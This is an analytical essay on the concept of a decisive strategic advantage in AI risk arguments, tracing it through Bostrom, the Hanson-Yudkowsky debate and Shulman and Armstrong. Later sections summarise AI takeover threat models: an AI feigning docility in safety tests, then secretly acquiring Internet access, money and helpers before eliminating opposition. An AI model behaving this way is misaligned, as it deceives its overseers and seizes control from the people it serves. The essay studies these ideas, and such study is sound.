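# Decisive strategic advantage as a concept in AI risk arguments

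## What the term means and where the question came from

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, gave his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A state with a large nuclear arsenal could fall short of this, because it can threaten to wreck the world without being able to govern it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, likewise says that domination may demand much more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from every existing and future attack.

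Bostrom defines superintelligence, the subject of his book, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it almost identically, as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which may take days or decades. A fast takeoff matters here because it can turn a small head start into a large one. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage could set up a singleton with itself at the top, but it could also choose not to, and a singleton can arise in other ways, such as by treaty.

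Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe need a claim about the AI's power as well as its goals. A machine with terrible goals does little lasting harm if people can switch it off, outvote it or defeat it by force. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm made disaster depend on the machine having different goals from ours and having become so much more powerful than humans that we cannot stop it. A decisive strategic advantage is a strong version of the power condition, and Bostrom's argument for catastrophe relies on it.

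### Two readings of the advantage

Whether someone is the tallest person in a room depends on who else is in it. A woman who is two metres tall can stop being the tallest because someone taller walks in, even though her own height hasn't changed.

On the relative reading, an AI has a decisive strategic advantage over particular rivals and defences at a particular time, and would lose it if the rivals caught up or the defences improved. On the capability-only reading, a sufficiently capable AI has the advantage whatever its rivals and defences are. The main question about the concept's history since 2014 is whether writers moved from the relative reading to the capability-only reading and, if so, whether they had good grounds for doing so.

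The word "advantage" favours the relative reading, since an advantage is always over somebody. The EA Forum entry makes this point explicitly, noting that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. A company of modern infantry would have been an overwhelming force in the eleventh century but is a minor one now.

The capability-only reading may still be coherent. Someone four metres tall would be the tallest person in any room on Earth, and we know this without checking the room because nobody else comes close to that height. If superintelligence is like that, a writer may reasonably skip the comparison. But an argument from superintelligence to world domination needs a similar premise about how strong the opposition can get, and this premise is harder to establish because the opposition may include other AIs. The usual definitions of superintelligence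 do not supply it. They compare the machine only with human beings, so two projects could both build a superintelligence in the same year, even though they could not both rule the world.

### A single agency and everyone else

Most of this vocabulary is older than the 2014 book. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002 and described two characteristic powers of a single agency at the top of the world order. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. Both powers depend on what other actors are within reach, so Bostrom noted that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

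Bostrom's concept of a singleton was broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, and even a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour each other. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He also warned that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad, with no healthier society left to invade it, overtake it or receive its emigrants.

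The note presents superintelligence as one of many possible singletons. Bostrom wrote that a friendly superintelligent machine would qualify, assuming nobody else was strong enough to endanger it or block its plans. He would not have needed that assumption if he had thought in 2005 that superintelligence brings supremacy by itself. The route he described also depends on one agency's advantage over others. It gains a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (the building of machines atom by atom), then uses its superior technology to stop the others from catching up. He cited the engineer K. Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*, for this route, so the idea was never specific to AI.

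One passage slightly supports the opposite, capability-only reading. Bostrom's list of outcomes that a good singleton could prevent includes one party, whether a state, a small elite or a lone person, gaining "a decisive technological advantage (such as superintelligence or advanced molecular nanotechnology)" and using it against everyone else. The parenthesis names the technology as if it were the advantage, so read alone it suggests that having the technology is enough. In context, though, the sentence is clearly about one party having something that everyone else lacks.

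### Whether one project could outgrow the world

In his note, Bostrom treated the decisive lead as a possibility and did not discuss how likely it was. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up that question in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

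Hanson opened with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. The company plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents but will keep the main results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to "take over the world", by which Hanson meant enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Hanson was comparing one firm with the rest of the economy, and success would mean dominating the world's markets, which is much less than Bostrom's complete domination.

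His real-life test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought no one had come closer to carrying out the UberTool plan. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, dispersed, and displaced hardly anyone. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that a small team working alone has no access to most of the small ones because they usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should fare better.

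Yudkowsky replied that a plausible UberTool would have to be an innovation of the same order as the first animal brains or human brains, and that even farming set too low a standard. He thought the human brain differed from Engelbart's laboratory mainly in how strongly early gains help to win later ones and in recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Engelbart's tools made his engineers somewhat more productive but did not change the engineers themselves. An AI that rewrites its own design has a tighter feedback loop. This difference is real, but it leaves open how many of Hanson's thousands of small insights a machine could generate alone. Hanson replied that he saw no reason why AIs should enjoy more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

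The most useful part of the exchange for the later concept is Hanson's list of factors that affect how far apart competitors end up. He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone and asked how much better the best would be than the second best, the average and the worst. The spread is wider when firms differ more in resources, when earlier wins help secure later ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, buy inputs from each other or own shares in each other, and when antitrust authorities step in. With more competitors, the best beats the second best by less but the average by more. This matters when discussing a "lead" in AI, because a project could be far ahead of the average project, and of ordinary humans, but only slightly ahead of its closest competitor.

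Hanson observed that the form of life that includes humans seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread their gains much more widely. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, which he took as a good sign for the future. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list, saying only that the post should have been called "Local vs. Global Takeoff", and added several more. One was that an AI that seizes poorly defended computing power on the Internet may then defend it against other AIs, whereas a good design can serve many users at once. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed very widely about how far ahead the winner would finish, but they agreed almost completely on what would decide it, and neither inferred dominance from intelligence alone.

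Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to Bostrom's later definition in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), a post in the same debate. Hanson pressed Yudkowsky to define a "winner take all" technology and to place it on a continuum with familiar ones. He wrote that if Yudkowsky now meant that one party would probably gain the choice of turning itself into a singleton in Bostrom's sense, they needed new terms for the features of technology that might give it that choice. The term decisive strategic advantage came to name such an option to take over, held by one party and not yet exercised. Hanson worried that believing in such technologies would encourage total war, as everyone fights to hold the option. Yudkowsky objected that he had been talking only about "large localized jumps in capability" and that it was Hanson who had made the leap to war. He thought people who expected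 such jumps would first ask how to avoid the war.

### A few months' lead between states

States, like firms and AI projects, could gain the lead. Shulman (2009) considered the question in international politics in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. Several writers had already called for regulation to slow AI down and allow time to make it safe. Others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such regulation, sometimes citing failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined this comparison, asking how much controlling software as capable as skilled humans would differ from controlling nuclear weapons.

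Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) set out the military side in an extended abstract, comparing a leading state with its nuclear-armed rivals. They began by playing down AI as a weapon. Drones had not upset the balance between major militaries, because a state slightly behind in drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack. They also did not expect any one generation of technology to give a decisive advantage over the one just before it. But they argued that a state might get several generations ahead. It might start an AI equivalent of the Manhattan Project, gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced systems, and use these to speed up all further research in an intelligence explosion, the process in which AIs design ever better successors.

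If an intelligence explosion packed ten years of ordinary progress into each month, to use an invented figure, a rival six months behind would be sixty years behind in technology. Shulman and Armstrong argued that a gap this large makes it much more probable that the leader could safely disarm its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. The gap is the lead in time multiplied by the speed of progress, so the advantage disappears if either factor is small. A state gains no advantage from a fast explosion if its rivals enter it on the same day. The gap also closes again if the leader's progress reaches a ceiling before it has acted.

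Shulman and Armstrong used the history of nuclear weapons to estimate the likely length of the lead. The first five nuclear powers tested their weapons in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, which suggests gaps of years. But two of the followers had drawn on the leader's work, as they noted, since Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it. Five tests of one technology are also limited evidence, and the analogy may overstate how long a lead in AI would last. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, conspicuous equipment, while AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware. Shulman and Armstrong made this point when discussing treaties, and concluded that violations would be hard to detect. It is at least as natural to conclude that a lead would be hard to keep, since an imitator faces fewer obstacles too. They left the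 matter open, and said that a local intelligence explosion would depend on the balance between a project's internal growth and the diffusion of its technology to others.

The abstract contains two other ideas that stayed in the debate for years. Shulman and Armstrong wrote that many systems could appear benevolent in safety tests while they are weak, then cause great harm once they are in a stronger position. They also wrote that each competitor in an arms race has a reason to accept a higher risk of an accident in exchange for speed, since an accident would threaten everyone while the gains would go to the winner. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this second idea into a formal model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first AI, each choosing how much safety to give up, and the model finds the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing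 only its own. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger, and so, surprisingly, can more information. The model doesn't cover what happens after the race, and it assumes that the first AI will be "very powerful and transformative".

That assumption was common among writers on the intelligence explosion, and it came with a change in whom the AI was compared against. In Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), the explosion leads fairly rapidly to systems "whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". This is a demanding standard, but it compares the systems only with humans without their machines. It leaves out rivals with AIs of their own a few months behind, such as Hanson's second-best firm and Shulman's rival state.

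## 2014: the advantage as a lead over other projects

Bostrom introduced the decisive strategic advantage in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He had argued in chapter 4 that the takeoff would probably be quick. In chapter 5 he asked whether one project would get "so far ahead of the competition" that it could dominate the world (p. 78), or whether many projects would advance together, with none securing a lasting lead.

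Bostrom defined the takeoff as beginning when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult with access to modern information sources, and ending when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. He fixed both human baselines at their levels at the time of writing (pp. 62–63), so neither depends on how far rival projects have got. After a slow takeoff, he wrote, several projects might have become enormously more capable without any of them ever having been far enough ahead to gain an overwhelming lead (p. 78). On this relative reading, the advantage depends on a lead over other projects, which is hard to reconcile with the view that superintelligence brings the advantage by itself.

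### What widens or narrows the lead

The effect of takeoff speed depends on how far apart the projects are. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects can go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a takeoff of moderate speed could produce either outcome, and called all of this a first-cut analysis (p. 78). In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that even a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive lead.

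Imitation narrows the lead, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Bostrom compared it to a headwind that slows the rider in front, but he warned against assuming that the headwind always gets stronger as the gap grows (p. 79). Just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders ahead, a project that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances, or may lack the equipment to use them. A leader with a long enough lead might also prevent leaks or sabotage its competitors' work. A small lead may therefore be harder to keep than a large one. Secrecy is difficult in the early stages because a follower can learn a lot from very little information. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose announcement included a graph of performance against computing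 effort and made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

Human organisations also lose efficiency as they grow. They become bureaucratic, and their staff have interests of their own, which makes trade secrets hard to keep. Bostrom expected these problems to limit an AI project for as long as people ran it (p. 79). An AI's modules need not have separate preferences, so a leading AI might grow without losing efficiency in the same way. It could also pursue a secret plan for a long time, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach or bribe. But in an endnote he added that an AI in its early stages could be especially easy to steal, since it is software that fits on a portable drive (p. 275).

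A small company could be years ahead of every rival and still be unable to resist a government that has no project of its own. The government might tax the company's project, seize it or break it up under competition law (p. 79). Bostrom expected governments that saw superintelligence coming to nationalise promising projects on their own territory. They might also acquire foreign projects through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery or war, and destroy those they could not acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent (p. 84).

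Governments might fail to act in time. Watching a few well-funded projects is fairly easy, but a secret project could hide behind ordinary software development, and officials might not take the subject seriously. Bostrom pointed out that the Manhattan Project started only after an extraordinary effort by a few physicists, and that Roosevelt stayed sceptical even when it reached full scale (p. 85).

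Countries could also avoid a race by joining a single project. If they gave it enough resources, it would have a good chance of finishing first, especially if any rival had to stay small to escape detection (p. 86). Bostrom thought this would be difficult for a technology with such large security implications. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share the missile defences the United States was planning. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows (pp. 86–87).

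### Six races between the superpowers

To gauge how long a lead might last, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important (pp. 80–82).

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
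| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom called the gaps in his table very approximate and concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The size of a gap depends on what counts as catching up, as the fusion bomb shows. The table dates the Soviet bomb to 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a device that used fusion reactions. But the 36-month gap fits only the 1955 test, which Bostrom described in an endnote as the first "true" fusion bomb (p. 275). If the earlier test counts, the gap was about nine months.

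Three of the six gaps were four months or less, and the other three were three years or more. The average of all six, about 26 months, is not close to any of them. The six-month lead in Bostrom's main example is longer than the three short gaps and shorter than the three long ones.

These races show that a rival with the resources of a superpower, good spies and a strong fear of falling behind can catch up within about five years. They are weaker evidence about AI, because all six come from one rivalry, four drew on the same rocket programmes, and all required large physical installations. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison because they need no new infrastructure. Academics discovered two of the main methods of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, and it emerged later that British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s, so secrecy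 had protected a lead of several years. He thought large software projects might be closer still, but their developers release them in instalments and competing products do different things, so it is hard to say when one has caught up with another (p. 82). Direct measurements of the gaps between AI developers are now better evidence than any of these cases.

The length of a lead also doesn't determine its value. The Soviet Union put a man in space a month before the United States did, and gained prestige but no power to coerce anyone. The United States had the longest lead, 60 months, in missiles with several warheads, but the Soviet Union kept its nuclear deterrent throughout. Bostrom's figures help estimate how long an AI project might stay ahead, but not what it could do in that time.

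Over the centuries, followers have caught up faster. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain about a thousand years after the Chinese. Bostrom thought globalisation and surveillance might shorten the lag further but would not eliminate it. Some projects will have better staff or luckier ideas, and a rival that chose a worse approach may need many months to switch even if it can watch the leader closely (p. 82). In the comments on Grace's summary of the chapter, one reader asked why a government that could see the leader's code would not just run it. Another replied that the code might be specific to the leader's computing resources, and that the follower might take a while to accept that its own technology would not win.

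### A six-month lead in a twelve-month takeoff

One project can gain a decisive strategic advantage even if another is in takeoff at the same time. Bostrom illustrated this with an example that depends on the crossover, the point after which an AI's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than the work of others (pp. 63, 82). In the example, a takeoff lasts twelve months, with nine to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before the next.

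If the leader starts at month 0, it reaches the crossover at month 9 and strong superintelligence at month 12. The follower starts at month 6 and reaches them at months 15 and 18, so it is still three months short of the crossover when the leader reaches strong superintelligence.

Bostrom concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, and with it the opportunity to disable the competing projects and take permanent control (p. 83). The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion also requires that three months be long enough for the leader to disable its rivals. Whether it is depends on how quickly the leader can find them and build whatever it needs in the physical world, and on whether anyone can retaliate in the meantime. For example, a state with nuclear submarines could still use them even if its AI project were behind. Bostrom asserted this premise without deriving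 it at this point in the book, though he said more in chapter 6 about what a superintelligence could do to its opponents.

The example also relies on a late crossover. If the crossover came after four months, the follower would reach it at month 10, two months before the leader finished, and both projects would be in the explosive phase together. Grace raised a different doubt. Before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from outside the AI, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. This objection is good if the outside work is mainly better chips and published research, which rivals can use too, but weaker if most of it comes from the leader's own staff.

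### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

Bostrom compared the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill. The distance between them grows when the one in front reaches the top and starts to accelerate down the other side (p. 82). The second cyclist may stay exactly one minute behind the first, but a cyclist covers far more road in a minute going downhill than climbing.

The equations in his Box 4 (pp. 75–77) make it possible to calculate this effect, although he did not apply them to two projects. He wrote the growth of a system's intelligence, I, as the skilled effort that goes into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, meaning how hard it is to improve. In the simplest case, all the effort comes from the AI itself and recalcitrance is a constant, k. Then

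dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = A·e^(t/k).

A follower that is L months behind has I = A·e^((t − L)/k). Dividing the leader's intelligence by the follower's gives e^(L/k), which does not depend on the date t. So under exponential growth, a fixed lead in time gives a constant ratio of capability. If capability doubles every 18 months, a project with a six-month lead is always about 1.26 times as capable as its follower.

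The result changes if the AI also becomes easier to improve as it gets smarter. Suppose that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Then

dI/dt = I²/k, which gives I = k/(T − t),

where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The follower's curve is the same but reaches infinity L months later, so its intelligence is k/(T + L − t). The ratio between them is

(time left + lead)/(time left),

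where the time left is T − t, counted on the leader's curve. A six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable with six months left, three times as capable with three months left, and seven times as capable with one month left. The lead is six months long throughout.

This simplifies Box 4, where Bostrom also included a constant amount of effort from outside the AI. With that term and his figure of one doubling every 18 months before the crossover, the ratios are about 2.3 with six months left and 7.9 with one month left, so the simpler formula slightly understates the effect.

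Bostrom noted that growth would depart from such a curve as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner (p. 76). Once the leader's progress levels off, a follower that nobody stops reaches the same level six months after the leader did, so the large ratio between them is temporary. A leader that only wanted to remain the most capable project in the world would have to keep finding new ways to improve.

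These ratios compare the leader only with its closest follower. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a short dissent to Grace's summary, compared a single team with the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A commenter objected that the team could concentrate on a smaller target, such as the world's armies. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. His figure can be compared only roughly with Box 4, because productivity and intelligence are different quantities. Under the simplified formula, a six-month lead becomes a ratio of 10,000 only in the last half-hour before infinity, where the formula is unreliable. Christiano did agree with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability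 could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world.

Forethought applies the same mathematics to national economies. If all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If growth speeds up with size, as in the second equation, the largest economy pulls away from the others. But a group of countries that trade with each other grows like one large economy, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest if the rest traded freely among themselves. Forethought tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

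### The nuclear monopoly and the step to a singleton

To examine whether a project would use its advantage, Bostrom looked at the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. He wrote that the United States "may have had, or been in a position to achieve ..." (p. 87). It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible and then threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme, or carried out the threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among the prominent people who recommended threatening or launching a first strike.

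The American government tried a gentler approach with the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States would have given up its nuclear monopoly to an international agency, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union (p. 88).

Bostrom was right to be cautious about the American position, because the nuclear monopoly probably fell short of his definition. The United States had only a handful of bombs at first, and about 300 by 1950. The *Harmon Report* (1949), written by American officers, estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties, but concluded that it would not by itself bring about surrender or critically weaken the Soviet leadership's power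 over its people. After almost four years as the only nuclear power, the United States apparently still could not count on defeating its main rival with atomic bombs alone. A larger arsenal might have changed this, which fits Bostrom's suggestion that the United States may have been in a position to achieve the advantage without yet having it.

Bostrom then considered what might hold a state back from world domination, and whether the same things would hold back an AI (pp. 88–89). People usually value additional resources less the more they already have. Few would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, so an agent that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent to them, and would accept them if the odds were slightly better.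 Bostrom thought an AI might have preferences of this kind. It might also lack the moral prohibitions and the sense of a social role that restrain many human decision-makers, and a superintelligence might be less uncertain about how an attempt to seize power would turn out.

Human conspirators also have reason to fear each other. In Bostrom's example, sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has reason to defend the existing rules. An AI that is a single agent does not have this problem, although Bostrom added in an endnote that a group of people controlling the AI might still have it (p. 277).

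The last restraint is the destruction that taking over the world would cause, which would have been almost unthinkable with nuclear weapons. But a country with a large enough technological lead might disarm all other countries without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily, and would find taking over far more tempting (p. 89).

Most of these arguments concern what an AI might be like, without establishing how likely that is. Its designers could give it limited wants or firm prohibitions, and Bostrom postponed the question of motivation to later chapters. The argument about cost depends instead on the size of the lead, so it applies as much to a government with a superintelligent AI as to the AI itself. Bostrom concluded that "a future power with superintelligence that obtained a sufficiently large strategic advantage" would be more likely to form a singleton (pp.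 89–90). He thus treated superintelligence and the advantage as separate conditions.

Bostrom's definition allows two rivals to have a decisive strategic advantage at the same time, a consequence he did not discuss. Suppose two states, possibly equal in capability, each have an AI that has found a way to disarm the other state completely if it strikes first. Each state has advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (p. 78), so both meet the definition, although they cannot both rule the world. Bostrom assumed that if projects were close enough together, none would have a decisive strategic advantage (p. 82), but this is true only if each could survive a first strike and respond to it.

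A stricter definition would require that the holder could dominate the world whatever its rivals did. Neither state would then have the advantage, because each would lose if the other struck first. A state would need to be able both to launch a first strike and to protect itself against one. Under Bostrom's definition, each state has the advantage only until the other acts, which gives both a reason to strike immediately.

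## 2014: power measured against other agents, and the passages that suggest otherwise

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a superintelligent AI that wanted to take control of the world could do so (p. 91). He wrote that an agent's ability to shape humanity's future depends partly on the "absolute magnitude" of its faculties and resources, such as how clever it is and how much capital it has. It also depends on their "relative magnitude" compared with those of other agents with conflicting goals (p. 99). The comparison is limited to agents with conflicting goals, since a powerful agent that wants the same outcome is not an obstacle.

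This is Bostrom's clearest statement of the relative reading. But other sentences in the same chapter suggest that a superintelligence could take over no matter which other agents existed. In chapter 8 he based his argument for catastrophe on the AI's power, so it may depend on which reading he meant.

### Six superpowers

Bostrom doubted that any single score could show how powerful a superintelligence would be. If we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, we would have no idea what it could do (p. 93). He instead listed six tasks that matter in a struggle for power, and said that a system has the corresponding superpower if it sufficiently excels at one of them (pp. 93–94). He later explained whom the system has to outdo (p. 104).

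| Superpower | What an AI could use it for | Whom the AI must outdo |
|---|---|---|
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming intelligent opposition | Strategic rivals |
| Social manipulation | Recruiting supporters, persuading people to release it, swaying governments | The people it wants to influence |
| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power, hijacking infrastructure and military robots | Computer security experts |
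| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | The rest of civilisation combined |
| Technology research | Creating military forces, surveillance and spacecraft | The rest of civilisation combined |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware | The rest of civilisation combined |

An AI has the economic productivity superpower only if it substantially outproduces everyone else in the world combined, whereas to hack a system, it only has to be better than the people guarding that system. In an endnote, Bostrom gave the example of a specialised AI that earns its owners several billion dollars a year. It would still lack the superpower, because the rest of the world economy would be about ten thousand times larger (p. 277).

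An AI can also lose one of these superpowers without getting any worse. Suppose it does one and a half times as much research as the rest of the world combined. If other AIs then double the rest of the world's research output, the first AI no longer exceeds it.

### Why two agents cannot both have the same one

Bostrom inferred that at most one agent can have a particular superpower at any given time (p. 104). He was right about intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity. If two AIs, A and B, both had the technology research superpower, each would exceed everyone else combined at technology research. A would then exceed B and B would exceed A, which is a contradiction.

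In symbols, let a and b be the capabilities of the two AIs and r the combined capability of everyone else. If capabilities add up, the two claims are

a > b + r and b > a + r.

Adding the two inequalities gives a + b > a + b + 2r, which is impossible because r cannot be negative. Simple addition suits economic output better than research, where two teams may duplicate each other's work. But the verbal argument needs only the weaker assumption that a group is at least as capable as its best member. If capabilities do add up, the holder must have more than half of the world's total, which only one agent can have.

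The inference also works for strategizing if the two AIs are rivals, because they cannot each be the better strategist. It fails for hacking and social manipulation, because two AIs could each be able to break into any network that human experts defend and to persuade almost anybody. Counting the other AI among the security experts doesn't necessarily make the inference work for hacking. If attack is easier than defence, each AI may be able to break into the other's systems, just as two states may each be able to disarm the other by striking first.

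Bostrom relaxed his rule in an endnote. He suggested that we might sometimes want to say that two AIs each have a superpower relative to a "field of action" that includes all of human civilisation but excludes the other AI (p. 279). Each AI would then have the superpower relative to humans but lack it relative to humans and the other AI combined. This is a good usage if the speaker specifies the field.

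*Superintelligence 8* (2014), Grace's summary of the chapter for the reading group, describes the six superpowers as relative to other nearby agents. She applied the strictest standard, exceeding the rest of civilisation combined, to all of them.

### A threshold that humanity has already passed

Bostrom did define one absolute measure of capability, the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. A set of capabilities exceeds it if a patient system alert to existential risks could use them to colonise and re-engineer much of the accessible universe, "if it faced no intelligent opposition or competition" (p. 100). Existential risks are those that threaten to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.

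The threshold depends on what Bostrom called indirect reach, meaning what an agent can achieve by first acquiring abilities it lacks. An unopposed agent can use the skills it has to develop the ones it is missing, so its starting level hardly matters above some minimum (p. 99). For example, it could work towards building probes that travel to other stars and copy themselves using material they find there (p. 100).

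This minimum is very low. Bostrom thought present-day humanity exceeds it, because a united and patient humanity could postpone dangerous technologies while it improved its education and collective decision-making (p. 103). Humans may even have passed it twenty thousand years ago, with stone axes, bone tools and fire (p. 104). He concluded that we fall short of such a future because we are neither a singleton nor, in the relevant sense, wise.

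The threshold concerns what an agent could do with the world once it had no opponents left, so passing it is almost no guide to who would win a contest. By this standard, both the United States and the Soviet Union had passed it by 1950, since either could have taken its time if it had been alone on the planet, but neither could dominate the other. Two superintelligences would also both be far above the threshold, and we could not infer from that which of them, if either, could defeat the other.

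A decisive strategic advantage depends on how capable an agent is compared with its rivals, so almost any level of capability is enough if it has none. Absolute capability is enough to determine whether an AI has this advantage only if its opponents' capability is fixed, because any gain in the AI's capability is then also a gain over them. In much of chapter 6, Bostrom kept the opposition fixed at roughly the level of humanity today, which explains most of the passages that seem to support the capability-only reading.

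### Passages that leave out the rivals

In one such passage from the preface, Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that our fate would likewise depend on the machine superintelligence. Once an unfriendly superintelligence existed, it would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences, and our fate "would be sealed" (p. vii). The book's abstract repeats the gorilla comparison, and neither version includes a second AI.

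The gorilla comparison supports a slightly different conclusion from the one Bostrom needed. Gorillas lost control of their future to humans, even though humans compete with each other and no single person or government has ever dominated the world. By analogy, humans could lose control to many competing AIs, none of which has a decisive strategic advantage.

In chapter 6, Bostrom wrote that a "full-blown superintelligence" would greatly excel at all six tasks and so would have all six superpowers (p. 93). If there are two superintelligences, this contradicts p. 104, which implies that at most one of them has the technology research superpower. He couldn't resolve the contradiction by saying that there will never be two, because in chapter 11 he described two projects that both emerge from the takeoff as superintelligent powers, a few days apart (p. 177).

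The simplest fix is to read p. 93 as a claim about a superintelligence in a world where everyone else is human. Bostrom made this assumption explicit two pages later, when he introduced his takeover scenario with an AI that "has as yet no peers" (p. 95). Even then, the claim does not follow from the usual definition of superintelligence. An AI could be a far better engineer than any human and still, if it ran on little hardware, do less engineering than millions of human engineers. For the claim to hold, the AI would also need to be productive on a very large scale. Bostrom may have meant "full-blown" to cover this, since he took the takeoff to end when an AI vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity.

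He also wrote that a project controlling the first superintelligence would "probably have a decisive strategic advantage" (p. 95). He added, as a point of paramount importance, that the superintelligence might itself be able to prevail against both the project and the rest of the world. The word "first" implies some lead, but the lead could be as short as an afternoon. In the context of chapter 5, his claim about the project summarizes the argument about leads, and "probably" covers the cases where the lead is too short, though someone who read only that claim could conclude that building a superintelligence first is enough.

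### The takeover scenario

Bostrom's scenario has four phases (pp. 95–97). Researchers build an AI that can improve itself, and it becomes better at this work than they are. Its capability then rises rapidly. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be docile while it gains access to the Internet, money or human helpers. When it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps first eliminating humanity along with any automatic systems that could offer "intelligent opposition" (p. 97). The last detail shows that Bostrom gave other machines some thought, although he treated them as things humans had built and the AI could destroy.

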